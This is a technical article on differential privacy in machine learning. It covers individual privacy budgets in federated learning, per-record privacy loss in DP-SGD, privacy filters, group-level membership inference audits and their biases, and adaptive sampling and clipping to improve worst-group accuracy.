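In federated learning, devices or institutions called clients train a shared model by sending model updates, rather than their data, to a central server. Privacy guarantees usually cover a client's whole dataset, so each client can have its own budget.

In *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling*, Lange, Borchardt and Rahm (2025) apply the Sample method to clients, choosing those with looser budgets for more training rounds. They trained for 420 rounds with an average of 30 clients per round. On handwritten digits grouped by writer, with 3,383 clients, accuracy rose from 90.7% when every client had ε = 1 to 93.5% when 37% of clients had ε = 2 and 9% had ε = 3.

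On CIFAR-10, the model did no better than guessing at the same budgets. With budgets ten times as large and classes spread unevenly over 500 clients, individual budgets raised accuracy from 16.8% to 25.4%, but a model without privacy reached 44.2%. On the digits, Lange and colleagues report 90.8% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for an earlier federated method based on Scale. They took the earlier figure from a separate publication, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gap.

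With client sampling, a client's exposure also depends on other clients' budgets. Kaiser and colleagues give the example of five institutions with equal amounts of data. If four collude, they control 80% of the budgets and can increase the fifth's exposure.

Clients can also use their budgets unevenly over time. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending* (Kiani, Kulkarni et al., 2025), each client takes part less often in early rounds and saves budget for later ones. Early rounds mostly learn broad features, which tolerate more noise, while later rounds learn finer details. The analysis suggests that clients with strict budgets gain most from saving. The schedule depends only on the budgets, not the data, so choosing it uses no extra privacy budget. The method was more accurate than the baselines on four datasets.

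### Who should choose

The case for individual budgets is that people who don't mind giving up some privacy can improve the model while everyone else keeps the protection they asked for. This only works if some people choose looser budgets. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who have no stake in the model's success will always pick the strongest protection on offer. It adds that the law may require the same guarantee for everyone.

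In their view, unequal protection makes more sense when an organisation trains a model on its own secrets. A trading company might protect the code for a secret investment strategy more strongly than its routine file-handling code. The company then both bears the privacy risk and benefits from the better model.

People may also choose without understanding the risk. Boenisch and colleagues warn that a developer could nudge them towards budgets that are too loose. They suggest offering a choice between high, medium and low protection, with an ethics committee or regulator setting the ε for each level. This makes the choice easier, but people still have to judge how sensitive their data is. Someone with an unusual and easily detected record may not know they need more protection.

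A person's choice of budget can also reveal private information. In a medical dataset, for example, people with and without cancer might tend to choose different budgets. Boenisch and colleagues argue that an outsider would find it hard to work out people's budgets from the finished model. They also discuss an older proposal to weaken the link between people's groups and their budgets by drawing each person's budget at random from a range that overlaps with other groups' ranges, but some people who asked for strong protection would then get the weakest level.

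According to Cyffers and Ziani, most research on individual privacy budgets assumes that people's choice of budget is unrelated to their data. That assumption is often doubtful when the data is sensitive. When it fails, INO-SGD reduces the harm to accuracy but doesn't hide people's choices.

Consent no longer justifies unequal budgets when the developer sets them. In one test on MNIST, Boenisch and colleagues adjusted each digit's budget by hand until the model was about equally accurate on all ten. The gap between the best and worst digits fell from 2.0 percentage points to 0.4, but the budgets ranged from ε = 0.5 for the 1s to 6.1 for the 9s. If the classes were groups of people, the hardest group to classify would have an ε twelve times as large as the easiest group's, without its members having agreed to it.

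## Privacy loss in an actual training run

Actual privacy losses differ between records even if the developer samples, clips and weights every record alike and gives everyone the same budget. The guarantee allows for gradients of length C at every step, but the model soon learns to classify many records correctly, and their gradients shrink well below C. Those records then have little effect on the model, so the finished model contains less evidence that they were in the data.

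Yu and colleagues measured these differences in work released in 2022 and published in 2023. The ordinary definition of privacy covers all records and all runs at once, so they had to define privacy for one record in one run.

### Fixing the run

Choose a record d and a set A of possible outputs. Training satisfies output-specific (ε, δ)-differential privacy for d at A if, for every dataset D and every subset S of A,

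Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D ∪ {d}) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. Here ε depends on both d and A. Its largest value over all records and all outputs is the ordinary ε.

An "output" in this definition is the whole sequence of models that training produces. Yu and colleagues fix every model except the last to the one from the observed run. This also fixes the gradient of d at each step, because a record's gradient depends only on the record and the current model. Other people's data affects that gradient only through the models it helped to produce.

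The batches and the noise stay random, so the calculation adds a privacy loss for d at every step, using the sampling rate q, whether or not d was in that step's batch.

(Read literally, the inequality is trivial for a fixed sequence of models. The noise is normally distributed, so any exact sequence has probability zero with or without d. The proof works instead with a process in which every step starts from the observed model, whatever the step before it produced, and the reported ε describes that process.)

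### One step with two gradients

In the two-group example with uniform sampling, q = 0.0085 and σ = 2. One record has a gradient of length C and another has one of length 0.2C. The shorter gradient has the same effect as a weight of 0.2 applied after clipping, so its record has an effective noise multiplier of 10. At order 2, the privacy loss from one step is 0.000021 for the record with the longer gradient and 0.00000073 for the other, about 28 times less. The table extends the calculation to the whole run, using the central-limit approximation for ε at δ = 0.00001.

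| Gradient length | Order-2 loss over 5,000 steps | ε |
|---|---|---|
| C throughout | 0.103 | 1.2 |
| C for 1,000 steps, then 0.2C | 0.024 | 0.5 |
| 0.2C throughout | 0.004 | 0.2 |

The record in the middle row incurs 88% of its privacy loss in the first fifth of training. A record that the model learns late, or never learns, keeps losing privacy at the full rate. All three records have the same guarantee, an ε of about 1.2.

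### Tracking every record

To do this for a real dataset, Yu and colleagues run a second calculation alongside DP-SGD:

1. Every K steps, compute the gradient of every record in the dataset, not only those in the batch, and note its length, or C if it is longer.
2. Round each length to the nearest multiple of C/100.
3. At each step, look up the RDP cost for that length at several orders and add it to the record's running total.
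4. After training, convert each record's total to ε.

Rounding the gradient lengths makes the privacy calculation practical. Without it, 50,000 records and 200 updates of the gradient lengths could produce ten million different lengths, each needing its own numerical calculation. That took more than seven hours on five processor cores. With rounding to at most 100 different lengths, it took under three seconds.

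The recorded gradient lengths go out of date between updates, so the results are estimates. Yu and colleagues compared them with exact values for 1,000 random records and found a correlation above 0.99, even when the lengths were updated only once every two passes through the data. They also tried clipping each gradient to its last recorded length, which makes the accounting exact for the observed run. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 74.1% to 74.0%.

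### How far records and classes differ

The experiments used small image classifiers, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models. The table gives the results for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with δ = 0.00001.

| | Guarantee | Lowest tenth of records, up to | Median | Records at the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.43 | about 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 35% |

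On CIFAR-10, individual values of ε ranged from 1.0 to 7.8. Most MNIST records stayed far below their limit, probably because the digits are easy to classify and their gradients shrink quickly.

Records that the model fit poorly lost the most privacy. The correlation between a record's ε and the logarithm of its final training loss was above 0.9 on every dataset. The same pattern held for classes. On CIFAR-10, cats had the lowest test accuracy and an average ε of 7.3, which was 44.2% higher than the average of about 5.1 for automobiles, the class with the highest accuracy.

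If these were ordinary guarantees, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members could correctly flag at most about 22% of records with the cats' value and 12% of those with the automobiles' value. The cats' average was also close to 7.8, the highest loss that clipping allows, so the 44% figure may understate the underlying difference in gradients.

On the UTKFace images, the task was to predict gender. Individual values ran from 0.1 to 4.5, and the average for the least accurate group was 35.1% higher than for the most accurate one. (Other work, including *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, looks for such gaps with attacks.)

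These percentages depend on the clipping bound as well as the data. In another test on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, Yu and colleagues set the bound to different multiples of M, the median gradient length at the start of training. About 2% of records reached the worst case at 1.5M, and nearly 70% did at 0.1M. The noise shrinks with the bound, so a gradient of a given length stands out more under a small bound. Lowering the bound from 1.5M to 0.5M raised the average ε from 4.8 to 7.4 for cats and from 4.2 to 5.5 for ships, which widened the gap between the two classes from 14% to 35%.

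### Whether group size explains the gap

On CIFAR-10 it can't, because every class has 5,000 training images. Cats lost more privacy than automobiles because the model found them harder.

Group size seems unlikely to explain the gap in average ε on UTKFace. Yu and colleagues used about 7,000 images that the dataset's curators labelled White, 3,500 Black, 2,800 Indian and 2,000 Asian. The Asian group was the smallest and had the lowest accuracy, which is consistent with a size effect, but the highest accuracy was for the Indian group, the second smallest. The Asian group's average ε was 35.1% higher than the Indian group's. A difference of 800 images seems too small to produce that gap when the much larger White group had lower accuracy than the Indian group. Groups with lower accuracy generally had a higher average ε, so the ranking by ε is unlikely to follow size either.

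The rare 8s in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment had long gradients, which suggests that a group's size may still contribute to its privacy loss. A model takes longer to learn records that are rare in its training data, and their gradients stay long until it does.

Difficult images, rare images and wrongly labelled images all produce long gradients, and the privacy accounting uses only the length. Yu and colleagues balanced the labels within each racial group, which removes label imbalance as a possible cause. But they did not check the labels or vary a group's size while holding its difficulty fixed, so their results don't separate the effects of difficulty, size and label noise. Training on equal-sized samples of every group, then shrinking one group at a time, would help isolate the effect of size.

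Yu and colleagues suggest collecting more data from the groups with the highest ε. They warn that giving these groups' existing records more weight would widen the privacy gap. More data should help if a group's ε is high because the group is too small. It would help less if the cause is ambiguous images, and little if the cause is wrong labels.

### Using up the unused budget

If most records stay below their limit, the developer can use what is left. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) presents an algorithm that gives every record the same budget B for its total RDP loss. Before each step, the algorithm computes how much privacy each record would lose, given the current model, and leaves out any record whose total loss would exceed B.

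When every record takes part in every step, a record's privacy loss in each step is proportional to the square of its gradient's length. If the budget covers 100 steps at length C, a record whose gradients have length 0.2C can take part in 2,500 steps. Feldman and Zrnic's version for gradient descent also shrinks a record's last gradient to fit its remaining budget.

The usual rule for adding RDP losses requires the cost of each step to be fixed in advance. Here the costs depend on earlier outputs, because those determine the gradients. Feldman and Zrnic prove that addition still works. Let P and P′ be the probabilities of the outputs so far with and without a given record, and let ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on be the costs of its steps. They follow the quantity

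(P/P′)^α · exp(−(α − 1)(ρ₁ + … + ρ_t)),

with the outputs drawn from training without the record. It starts at 1. Each step can raise the average of (P/P′)^α by a factor of at most exp((α − 1)ρ_t), and the discount on the right cancels that rise, so the quantity never grows on average. If the costs can't add up to more than B in any run, the average of (P/P′)^α is at most exp((α − 1)B), which is the definition of (α, B)-RDP.

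The decision to drop a record must depend only on that record and on earlier outputs. If it also depended on other people's records, a person whom the filter had dropped could still influence the model by changing which other records are used. Feldman and Zrnic therefore define a record's privacy loss as the largest loss it could have in any dataset containing it. For a noisy gradient sum, this maximum is easy to compute from the record's own gradient.

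Everyone has the same formal guarantee, B. A filter makes realised privacy losses more equal mainly by allowing larger losses for easy records, and it doesn't reduce the losses of records that had already reached the limit.

*Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela, 2022) presents a tighter filter that adds up squared values of μ instead of RDP losses. In one setting, it allowed 495 steps, compared with 420 for the RDP version at the same ε.

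Another experiment measured how filtering affects patients with and without pneumonia, with and without a heart attack, and with no condition. The model was trained on the MIMIC-III hospital database to predict which of 25 acute conditions a patient had. Before filtering, the groups with the lowest average ε also had the lowest losses. Filtering brought the groups' average ε closer together but widened the differences in accuracy. Loss fell further for the group that already had the lowest loss, on both training and test data, while it rose for the other groups.

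Some groups lost accuracy under filtering, as we should expect if hard records use up their privacy budget early and the remaining steps train on the easy ones. With well-chosen training settings, filtering hardly improved overall performance, so there was little gain to offset those losses. *S-BDT* (2023) applies the same kind of filter to boosted decision trees, where records that still have budget can contribute to further rounds.

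### Tighter filters

RDP overstates ε somewhat. Tracking each record's full trade-off curve, as numerical accountants in effect do, gives a tighter bound. But Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) prove in *f-Differential Privacy Filters* that stopping when this curve crosses a limit is not a valid privacy filter, even for the sampled noisy sums in DP-SGD.

The problem arises when two possible continuations of training have curves that cross, so that one leaks more to an attacker who allows few false alarms and the other leaks more to an attacker who allows many. If the algorithm chooses between them after seeing an earlier output, the whole run can leak more than the running total on either path shows. Filters based on RDP or on μ remain valid. Tran and colleagues offer an approximate filter for sampled Gaussian noise, but it understates the privacy loss at realistic sampling rates.

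None of these filters takes into account the noise that training actually drew. A lucky draw may reveal almost nothing about a record, but counting only what each output revealed can fail to protect the record. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) gives a simple example in which each release publishes a person's secret with probability δ and is blank otherwise. A blank release adds no privacy loss, so a filter that permits any release with at most a δ chance of breaking the limit will keep permitting releases, and the secret will eventually be published.

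Their own filter avoids this by capping the number of releases and making each decision one release ahead, without using the latest output. It keeps the chosen (ε, δ) guarantee for any kind of noise. Their later paper, *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026), constructs cases where a filter that uses actual outputs allows arbitrarily more releases than any filter that doesn't. Such gains are therefore possible in principle, but these cases don't show how much DP-SGD would gain.

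### Averaging over runs

Yu and colleagues' ε treats the intermediate models as given. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) object in *Gradients Look Alike* that this guarantee is weaker than differential privacy, because those models are random in real training. Removing the record also changes the models' distribution, which may itself reveal something about the record.

Thudi and colleagues instead fix the dataset and the record, and compare everything training could produce on the dataset with and without that record. This approach, called per-instance differential privacy, covers all runs on those two datasets, but no other datasets.

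The cost of a single step follows the same formula as before, with the record's own gradient length. The difficulty is adding up the steps when the models vary. Adding the worst case at every step would bring back the ordinary guarantee if some unlucky run could keep the record's gradients at C throughout. Thudi and colleagues prove a bound that uses an average over runs. In it, each step adds at most

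1/(p(α − 1)) · ln E[exp(p(α′ − 1)D)],

where D is the record's loss at that step, measured at a higher order α′, and E averages over the models that training might have reached. A large p pushes the average towards the worst run, while a small p makes α′ grow out of control. Setting p to three times the number of steps keeps α′ below 2α for long runs.

To estimate the average, the developer has to train the model several times. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, many records had much stronger per-instance protection than the ordinary guarantee, sometimes more than ten times stronger. Correctly classified records had stronger protection than misclassified ones, especially late in training, so the pattern that Yu and colleagues found doesn't depend on fixing one run. The bound is poor for the first few steps, when the higher order can make it worse than the ordinary one.

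Thudi and colleagues explain their results by the similarity between records. If many records produce nearly the same gradient, training would probably reach much the same model without any one of them. This suggests that members of small groups may get less privacy, because fewer other records resemble theirs.

In standard DP-SGD, though, an example's similarity to others has no direct effect on its privacy loss, because the noise has to mask each gradient on its own. Similar examples reduce that privacy loss only indirectly, by helping the model learn their shared pattern sooner, after which all their gradients shrink.

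A record's similarity to the rest of its batch would directly affect its privacy loss if the algorithm divided the gradient sum by the actual batch size instead of a fixed number. Adding a record with gradient g to a batch of 512 with mean gradient m would then move the mean by (g − m)/513, which is zero if g equals m. For this version, Thudi and colleagues find that larger batches can improve per-instance privacy because their means vary less. In ordinary DP-SGD, a higher sampling rate always reduces privacy.

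But dividing by the actual batch size is impractical. A batch might contain only one or two records, so the worst-case change in the mean is on the order of C, compared with C/512 for a fixed divisor of 512. The ordinary guarantee would therefore need hundreds of times as much noise.

### What a developer can disclose

A realised loss describes one finished run, so the developer can't promise it in advance, and a consent form can state only the guarantee.

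The ε values are also private data. A high ε means the record was hard for the model to learn, which may mean the person is unusual in some way, so publishing the values would reveal information that DP-SGD is supposed to hide.

Feldman and Zrnic warn that even a low individual bound is not a formal privacy guarantee on its own, because the bound itself depends on the sensitive record. Suppose a healthy patient's record has an ε of 0.2, but would have had an ε of 1.2 if the patient had a rare disease. The patient's protection then depends on both figures, as it does when hiding group membership. An attacker who knows that the patient is in the data can look for signs of the disease, and finding none is evidence that the patient is healthy.

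These objections rule out publishing individual figures, but Yu and colleagues show that the developer can still tell each person their own ε without weakening anyone else's protection. The calculation uses only that person's record and the sequence of models, and DP-SGD's privacy guarantee already holds against an attacker who sees every model in the sequence. Feldman and Zrnic make the same point about the running totals in their filter.

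Disclosing per-instance figures needs more care, because they can depend on the whole dataset. Thudi and colleagues' method of estimating them also takes several training runs. If the developer trains ten models to compute a person's figure, disclosing it could incur the privacy loss of all ten.

The developer can release noisy summaries to the public. Yu and colleagues published the average and several percentiles of ε at an additional privacy loss of ε = 0.1, and these figures were off by about 1% on average.

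The same approach should work for group averages, as long as the groups are large and their sizes are public. With the sequence of models fixed, one record affects only its own ε, so on CIFAR-10 it can move the average of a class of 5,000 by at most 7.8/5,000, or about 0.0016. Standard Gaussian noise for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 would have a standard deviation of about 0.08, far less than the gap of 2.2 between cats and automobiles. For a group of 100 people, the standard deviation would be about 3.8, too large for the reported average to be useful, so the hardest groups to report on are the smallest ones, whose exposure may be most in question.

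A developer can also keep the figures internal, but then they must not influence what is released. Thudi and colleagues give the example of dropping the most exposed records and training again. The new model depends on the private figures, so the original guarantee no longer covers it. A filter can drop records safely only because its privacy proof accounts for that decision. Collecting more data for the groups with the highest ε carries the same risk, and it would be safer to choose those groups using noisy group averages.

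Disclosure may also lead people in groups with a high ε to ask for deletion more often, as Yu and colleagues point out. Deleting records can weaken the privacy of those that remain, so the people who stay in those groups could become more exposed.

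## Measuring leakage by group with attacks

A developer computes realised privacy losses from gradients and intermediate models, but an outsider usually sees only the finished model. To find out how much the finished model leaks about each group, the developer can attack it and compare how often the attack succeeds across groups.

Yu and colleagues also ran a simple membership inference attack based on each record's loss. Without differential privacy, success rates clearly differed between subgroups. With DP-SGD, every subgroup's rate was close to 50%, no better than guessing, even though average ε still differed between them. They warn that stronger attacks exist, so the result doesn't show that the groups leaked equally.

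### From attack accuracy to group risk

Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, train many models, each with some records left out, and have an attack guess whether a given record was in the training data. The record's advantage is

2 × (share of correct guesses) − 1,

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attack that is always right. A group's privacy risk is the average advantage over its records, and the disparity is the gap between the highest and lowest group risks. All three are easiest to read in percentage points.

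Suppose an attack on the two-group model is right 53% of the time for group A and 58% for group B. Its advantage is 6 points for A and 16 for B, so the disparity in risk is 10 points. With uniform sampling, the guarantee limits the advantage to about 13 points for any record, so a result of 16 would suggest a bug or a measurement error. With balanced batches, the limits are about 7 points for A and 58 for B, and both results are within them.

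The risk measured by an attack is only a lower limit on leakage. If the true average advantage in a group is 10 points, at least one of its records must have an ε of 0.2 or more (for negligible δ). *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) finds that different attacks detect different members, even when they are variants of one method that use different parts of the model's output. One attack may therefore miss leakage in a group that another attack would detect.

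### Where to set the threshold

Most of these audits compare each record's loss with a threshold. An attack that uses one threshold for all records can miss leakage from a group that the model fits badly. Most of the group's records may have losses above the threshold whether or not they were in the training data, so the attack labels them as non-members. The group then looks safe, even if its members consistently have lower losses than its non-members.

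Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, gave each subgroup its own attack threshold. They tested this on 2,500 artificial records in four subgroups, the smallest with about 50 records, and trained without differential privacy. Attack accuracy on the smallest subgroup rose from 52.9% to 61.8%, which raised its measured risk from 5.8 to 23.6 points. Accuracy on the other subgroups rose by at most 1.6 percentage points.

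Records within a group also vary in difficulty. A badly written 7 may have a high loss even when the model has trained on it, and a clear one may have a low loss even when it hasn't. Setting a separate threshold for each record solves this, because the threshold is based only on that record's losses under models trained with and without it.

### Auditing thousands of records with 400 models

The direct way to set a threshold for each record is a leave-one-out attack, which trains 200 models on the full dataset and 200 on the dataset without that record. For 10,000 records, that would take four million models. Yang and colleagues approximate it by auditing all the records at once:

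1. Flip a fair coin for each audited record.
2. Train one model without the records that came up heads, and another without those that came up tails. Each audited record is then in the training data of exactly one of the two.
3. Note the loss of every audited record on both models.
4. Repeat 200 times with new coin flips, which gives every record 200 losses as a member and 200 as a non-member.
5. Choose the threshold that best separates the two sets of losses for each record, and count the correct guesses.

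To check the approximation, they ran both methods on 600 MNIST images, 60 of each digit, using ordinary SGD. The results for single records sometimes differed considerably, but the average difference in attack accuracy stayed below one percentage point. A statistical test showed no sign that the error varied between digits, though the sample was too small to rule out small differences. The approximation is therefore better suited to comparing groups than to estimating one person's exposure.

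If the developer audits the whole training set, each model also trains on only about half of it. For a group of 100 people, the audit in effect measures leakage from a model trained on about 50 of them.

### What DP-SGD does to the disparity

Yang and colleagues compared the three kinds of threshold on a convolutional neural network, a standard design for images, trained on MNIST. They treated each digit as a group and used 1,000 images per digit, so group size can't explain any disparity. For DP-SGD they set ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001. The table gives the disparity in percentage points.

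| | SGD | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all records | 2.45 | 2.63 |
| One threshold per digit | 1.248 | 1.254 |
| One threshold per record | 4.92 | 3.54 |

DP-SGD seems to make the disparity slightly larger when the attack uses a shared threshold, but reduces it by 28% when each record has its own threshold. Yang and colleagues conclude that shared thresholds underestimate the risks and can reverse the comparison. They also think the increases contradict *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022), which proves that differential privacy limits disparity.

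The increases don't contradict that proof, because its limit of e^ε − 1 is far above 100 percentage points at ε = 10. The increases are also only 0.17 and 0.006 points. It seems safer to say that the attacks showed no clear change with shared thresholds and a fall with per-record thresholds.

The per-record audit found the same pattern on three other datasets: UTKFace, Adult and Law, a set of law-school records.

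| Disparity in percentage points | SGD | DP-SGD, ε = 10 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 4.92 | 3.54 | 1.83 |
| UTKFace, five ethnic groups | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.24 |
| Law, two racial groups | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Adult, men and women | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

On Law and Adult, accuracy barely changed. On the image datasets, the smaller disparity at ε = 1 came with lower accuracy, which fell from 95.9% to 89.1% on MNIST and from 85.9% to 81.6% on UTKFace. The disparity also depended on the type of model. On MNIST, a simple fully connected network had a disparity of 14.2 points with SGD, 7.5 at ε = 10 and 2.7 at ε = 1.

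To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues measured how much each digit contributed to training. In every batch, they added up a digit's gradients, divided the sum by the number of training images of that digit, and compared its length with the length of the batch's average gradient. Digits with larger contributions had higher privacy risks in all three types of model they tried, most clearly in the simpler ones. They later used this measure to set each group's clipping bound.

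The correlation comes from training with ordinary SGD on ten groups of equal size, so it may not hold in other settings. A group's summed gradient can also be misleading. If half of its gradients point one way and half point the opposite way, the sum is close to zero, but each record may still have a large gradient and a high privacy loss.

### Small samples and hindsight

Small groups are hard to audit because they provide few test cases. When an attack performs close to guessing, its measured advantage has a standard error of about 10 percentage points if it is tested on 50 members and 50 non-members, compared with 1 point for 5,000 of each. Random errors also tend to increase the measured disparity, because it is the gap between the highest and lowest group results. Ten equally exposed groups would show a disparity of about three standard errors, on average.

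More repetitions reduce random error, but they don't remove the bias that comes from choosing thresholds after seeing which records were members. Kulynych and colleagues demonstrated this bias by attacking models that ignored their training data, so the true risk was zero for every group. When they chose the best threshold for each group this way, the attack appeared to find leakage, and more of it in smaller groups. In a reconstruction of Chang and Shokri's test, the subgroup of 50 had an apparent risk of 4 points.

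Two other attacks passed the same test. One used the average training loss as its threshold. The other used shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data, to model what members look like. Kulynych and colleagues also disclose that a preprint of their work, *Disparate Vulnerability* (Yaghini, Kulynych and colleagues, 2019), used a biased method, so its numerical results are unreliable.

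The bias can be much larger than 4 points when losses take many values, because there are then more thresholds to choose from. With 25 members, 25 non-members and no real leakage, the best threshold gives an average advantage of about 16 points. With 500 of each, it gives about 4 points. Much of the 23.6 points that Chang and Shokri measured for their smallest subgroup could therefore come from this bias.

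Per-record thresholds also have this problem, although the bias no longer depends on group size. Yang and colleagues appear to choose each threshold using the same 400 losses they use to score the attack. If so, a record that leaked nothing would still have an apparent advantage of about 6 points. The bias shrinks as real leakage grows, so it makes groups look more alike, especially under DP-SGD, where there is less leakage. This bias could explain some of the fall from 4.92 to 3.54 points.

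This bias can't account for the whole pattern, because it could hide at most about 6 points of disparity, and for the fully connected network the disparity fell by more than 11 points between SGD and DP-SGD at ε = 1. A simple remedy is to choose the thresholds on half of the results and test them on the other half, as Yu and colleagues did.

Kulynych and colleagues also recommend testing whether a disparity is larger than chance would produce. They trained 200 models on different halves of the Adult dataset and compared racial groups within each model, using the average-loss threshold. For a small neural network, the overall risk was only 0.4 points, but the disparity between groups was statistically significant. Two of the smaller groups, with 353 and 1,303 people in the full dataset, differed in risk from larger ones. Because every split reuses the same people, the result is stronger evidence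 about this dataset than about the wider population.

### Changing a group's size

In *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability*, Truex, Liu and colleagues (2019) varied the share of automobiles in CIFAR-10 to isolate the effect of class size. When all classes were the same size, automobiles were less vulnerable to attack than the average class. As their share of the data fell, attacks on them became more successful.

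Kulynych and colleagues ran a similar test on artificial data, using the shadow-model attack to avoid hindsight bias. They kept one group at 2,500 records and varied the size of the other, which was harder to classify, from 100 to 2,500. The harder group's extra risk was greatest when that group was smallest. In the neural networks, a small but significant difference in risk remained when the groups were the same size, so size and difficulty both seem to matter.

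They then repeated the test with a private form of logistic regression that doesn't use DP-SGD. For ε between 0.1 and 10, they detected no significant disparity at any group size, but accuracy on the smaller group fell by 5 to 45 percentage points.

Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, offer an explanation for why group size affects leakage without differential privacy. They estimate how much training on a record changes the model's output for that record. If the groups have little in common, so that the model learns about each one almost entirely from that group's own records, the change is roughly proportional to 1/n_g. Training on a record in group B would then change the model's output for that record about nine times as much as it would for a comparable record in group A. The more the groups have in common, the less this applies, because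 the model also learns about B from A's records.

Even under DP-SGD, where group size drops out of the guarantee, small groups may come closer to its limit than large ones.

In experiments on six real datasets and one artificial one, Suleymanov and colleagues found that the smallest subgroups were the most exposed. Two of their three attacks chose the best threshold for each subgroup after seeing the results, which inflates the measured risk for small groups. They argue that the pattern is stable because results varied little over 20 runs, but this bias would be just as stable. Their third attack, which compares a model's confidence with that of shadow models, is better evidence for the pattern.

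With DP-SGD at ε = 8, attack accuracy was within two percentage points of guessing for most subgroups. The exceptions were mostly very small, including two subgroups of the Law data that each made up less than 3% of the records in Chang and Shokri's version of the dataset. In subgroups that small, hindsight alone could raise an attack's apparent accuracy above 52%. The models also classified fewer than 5% of the records in these two subgroups correctly, with or without DP-SGD, so lower attack accuracy would not have made the models useful to the people in them.

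### When fairness constraints raise the risk

Chang and Shokri found that making a model equally accurate for every group can make its leakage less equal. On their artificial data, they required a model to have nearly the same error rates across groups for each true label. Training accuracy on the smallest subgroup rose from 48% to 81%, but test accuracy rose only from 42% to 54%. The model had met the requirement largely by memorising that subgroup's training records.

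The subgroup's measured risk rose from 23.6 to 38.4 points when the attack used a separate threshold for the subgroup, and from 5.8 to 21.6 points when it used one threshold for all records. The increase is about 15 points either way, so hindsight bias doesn't explain it. On the Law data, the risk for the subgroup with the lowest accuracy rose from 42 to 64 points.

A different method adjusted the model's predictions after training and equalized error rates on the artificial data, mainly by making the model worse for another subgroup. The smallest subgroup's privacy risk fell. Suleymanov and colleagues tested five fairness methods and found that none consistently raised or lowered privacy risk. The effect seems to depend on whether the model fits a group's own training records more closely.

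Chang and Shokri did not test DP-SGD, and its guarantee limits such memorisation. But a loss weight applied before clipping could still increase the leakage an attack measures in a small group, even though the group's guarantee stays the same.

### Averages can hide exposed records

Suppose an attack always identifies 50 people in a group of 1,000 and can only guess about the rest. The group's risk is 5 points, the same as if the attack had a 5-point advantage on every person. Using a separate threshold for each record makes the 50 easier to detect, but averaging the results across the group hides them. The developer should also report how risk is spread within each group, for example by giving the average for the most exposed 10% of its members.

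*Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in artificial text generated from private records. The attacker sees the generated text but not the model's losses, and looks for signs such as phrases the text shares with a particular record. The audit covers three ways of generating text, including one that trains a language model with DP-SGD. It compares randomly chosen records with unusual ones and with records that have rare labels.

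Without differential privacy, the best attack identified between 34% and 61% of the high-risk members while wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of non-members. With differential privacy, it identified at most about 18% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. However, differential privacy protected high-risk records less than random ones. High-risk records were easier to detect at every privacy budget tested, whereas targeting them gave the attacker little or no extra success without differential privacy.

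This comparison could be misleading if each kind of record had its own set of non-members, because some sets might be easier to tell apart from members than others. Sun and colleagues therefore also scored both kinds of record against the same non-members, and the difference remained.

Under differential privacy, about 40% of the measured leakage came from a tenth of the records. The most exposed records differed from one release to the next, and no feature of the records predicted which they would be. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the way each release is generated, although random error in the scores for single records could produce a similar pattern. Either way, a developer can't reliably predict from people's data who will be most exposed, and an audit of one release may not identify those exposed by the next.

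## Keeping guarantees equal while learning more from small groups

To make a model work better for a small or difficult group, a developer has to give that group's records more influence on training, but differential privacy limits that influence. Unfair accuracy is therefore harder to fix in private training than in ordinary training. Yu and colleagues warn that giving more weight to the records of badly served groups would widen the privacy gap.

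A group's influence depends on how many of its records enter a batch and how far each one can move the gradient sum. A developer can include more of the group's records in each batch and reduce how far each one can move the sum, so that each record keeps the same protection.

### Adaptive sampling and clipping

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues build an algorithm on this idea. They call it ASC, for Adaptively Sampled and Clipped Worst-case Group Optimization, and its aim is the highest possible worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model serves worst. The developer first chooses a batch size, a noise level and an RDP budget for each step. Every group has a weight. The weights start out equal and always sum to 1. Training then repeats these steps:

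1. Multiply the batch size by each group's weight and round the result, which gives the group's quota.
2. Draw that many records at random from each group.
3. Divide each quota by the group's size to get its sampling rate, and find the largest clipping bound that keeps a record sampled at that rate within the budget.
4. Clip every gradient to its group's bound, add them all up, add noise once to the total, and update the model.
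5. At regular intervals, compute noisy average losses for the groups and raise the weights of those with high losses.

Step 3 has no simple formula, so the program searches for the bound numerically. A solution always exists, because a small enough bound meets the budget even if sampling gives no extra protection. The program can compute the bounds for all possible quotas before training starts.

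In the two-group example, suppose both weights are 1/2, so each group has a quota of 256. The noise stays at 2C, and the developer wants every record to have the same order-2 privacy loss per step as under uniform sampling, 0.000021. The clipping bound then falls to about 0.21C for group B and rises to about 1.6C for group A. These figures assume independent draws, and ASC's fixed quotas require a different formula. Matching the groups at order 2 doesn't match them exactly at every order, but the RDP accountant gives similar ε values, about 1.4 for group A and 1.3 for group B. With balanced batches and a shared clipping bound, they were 0.7 and 8.4.

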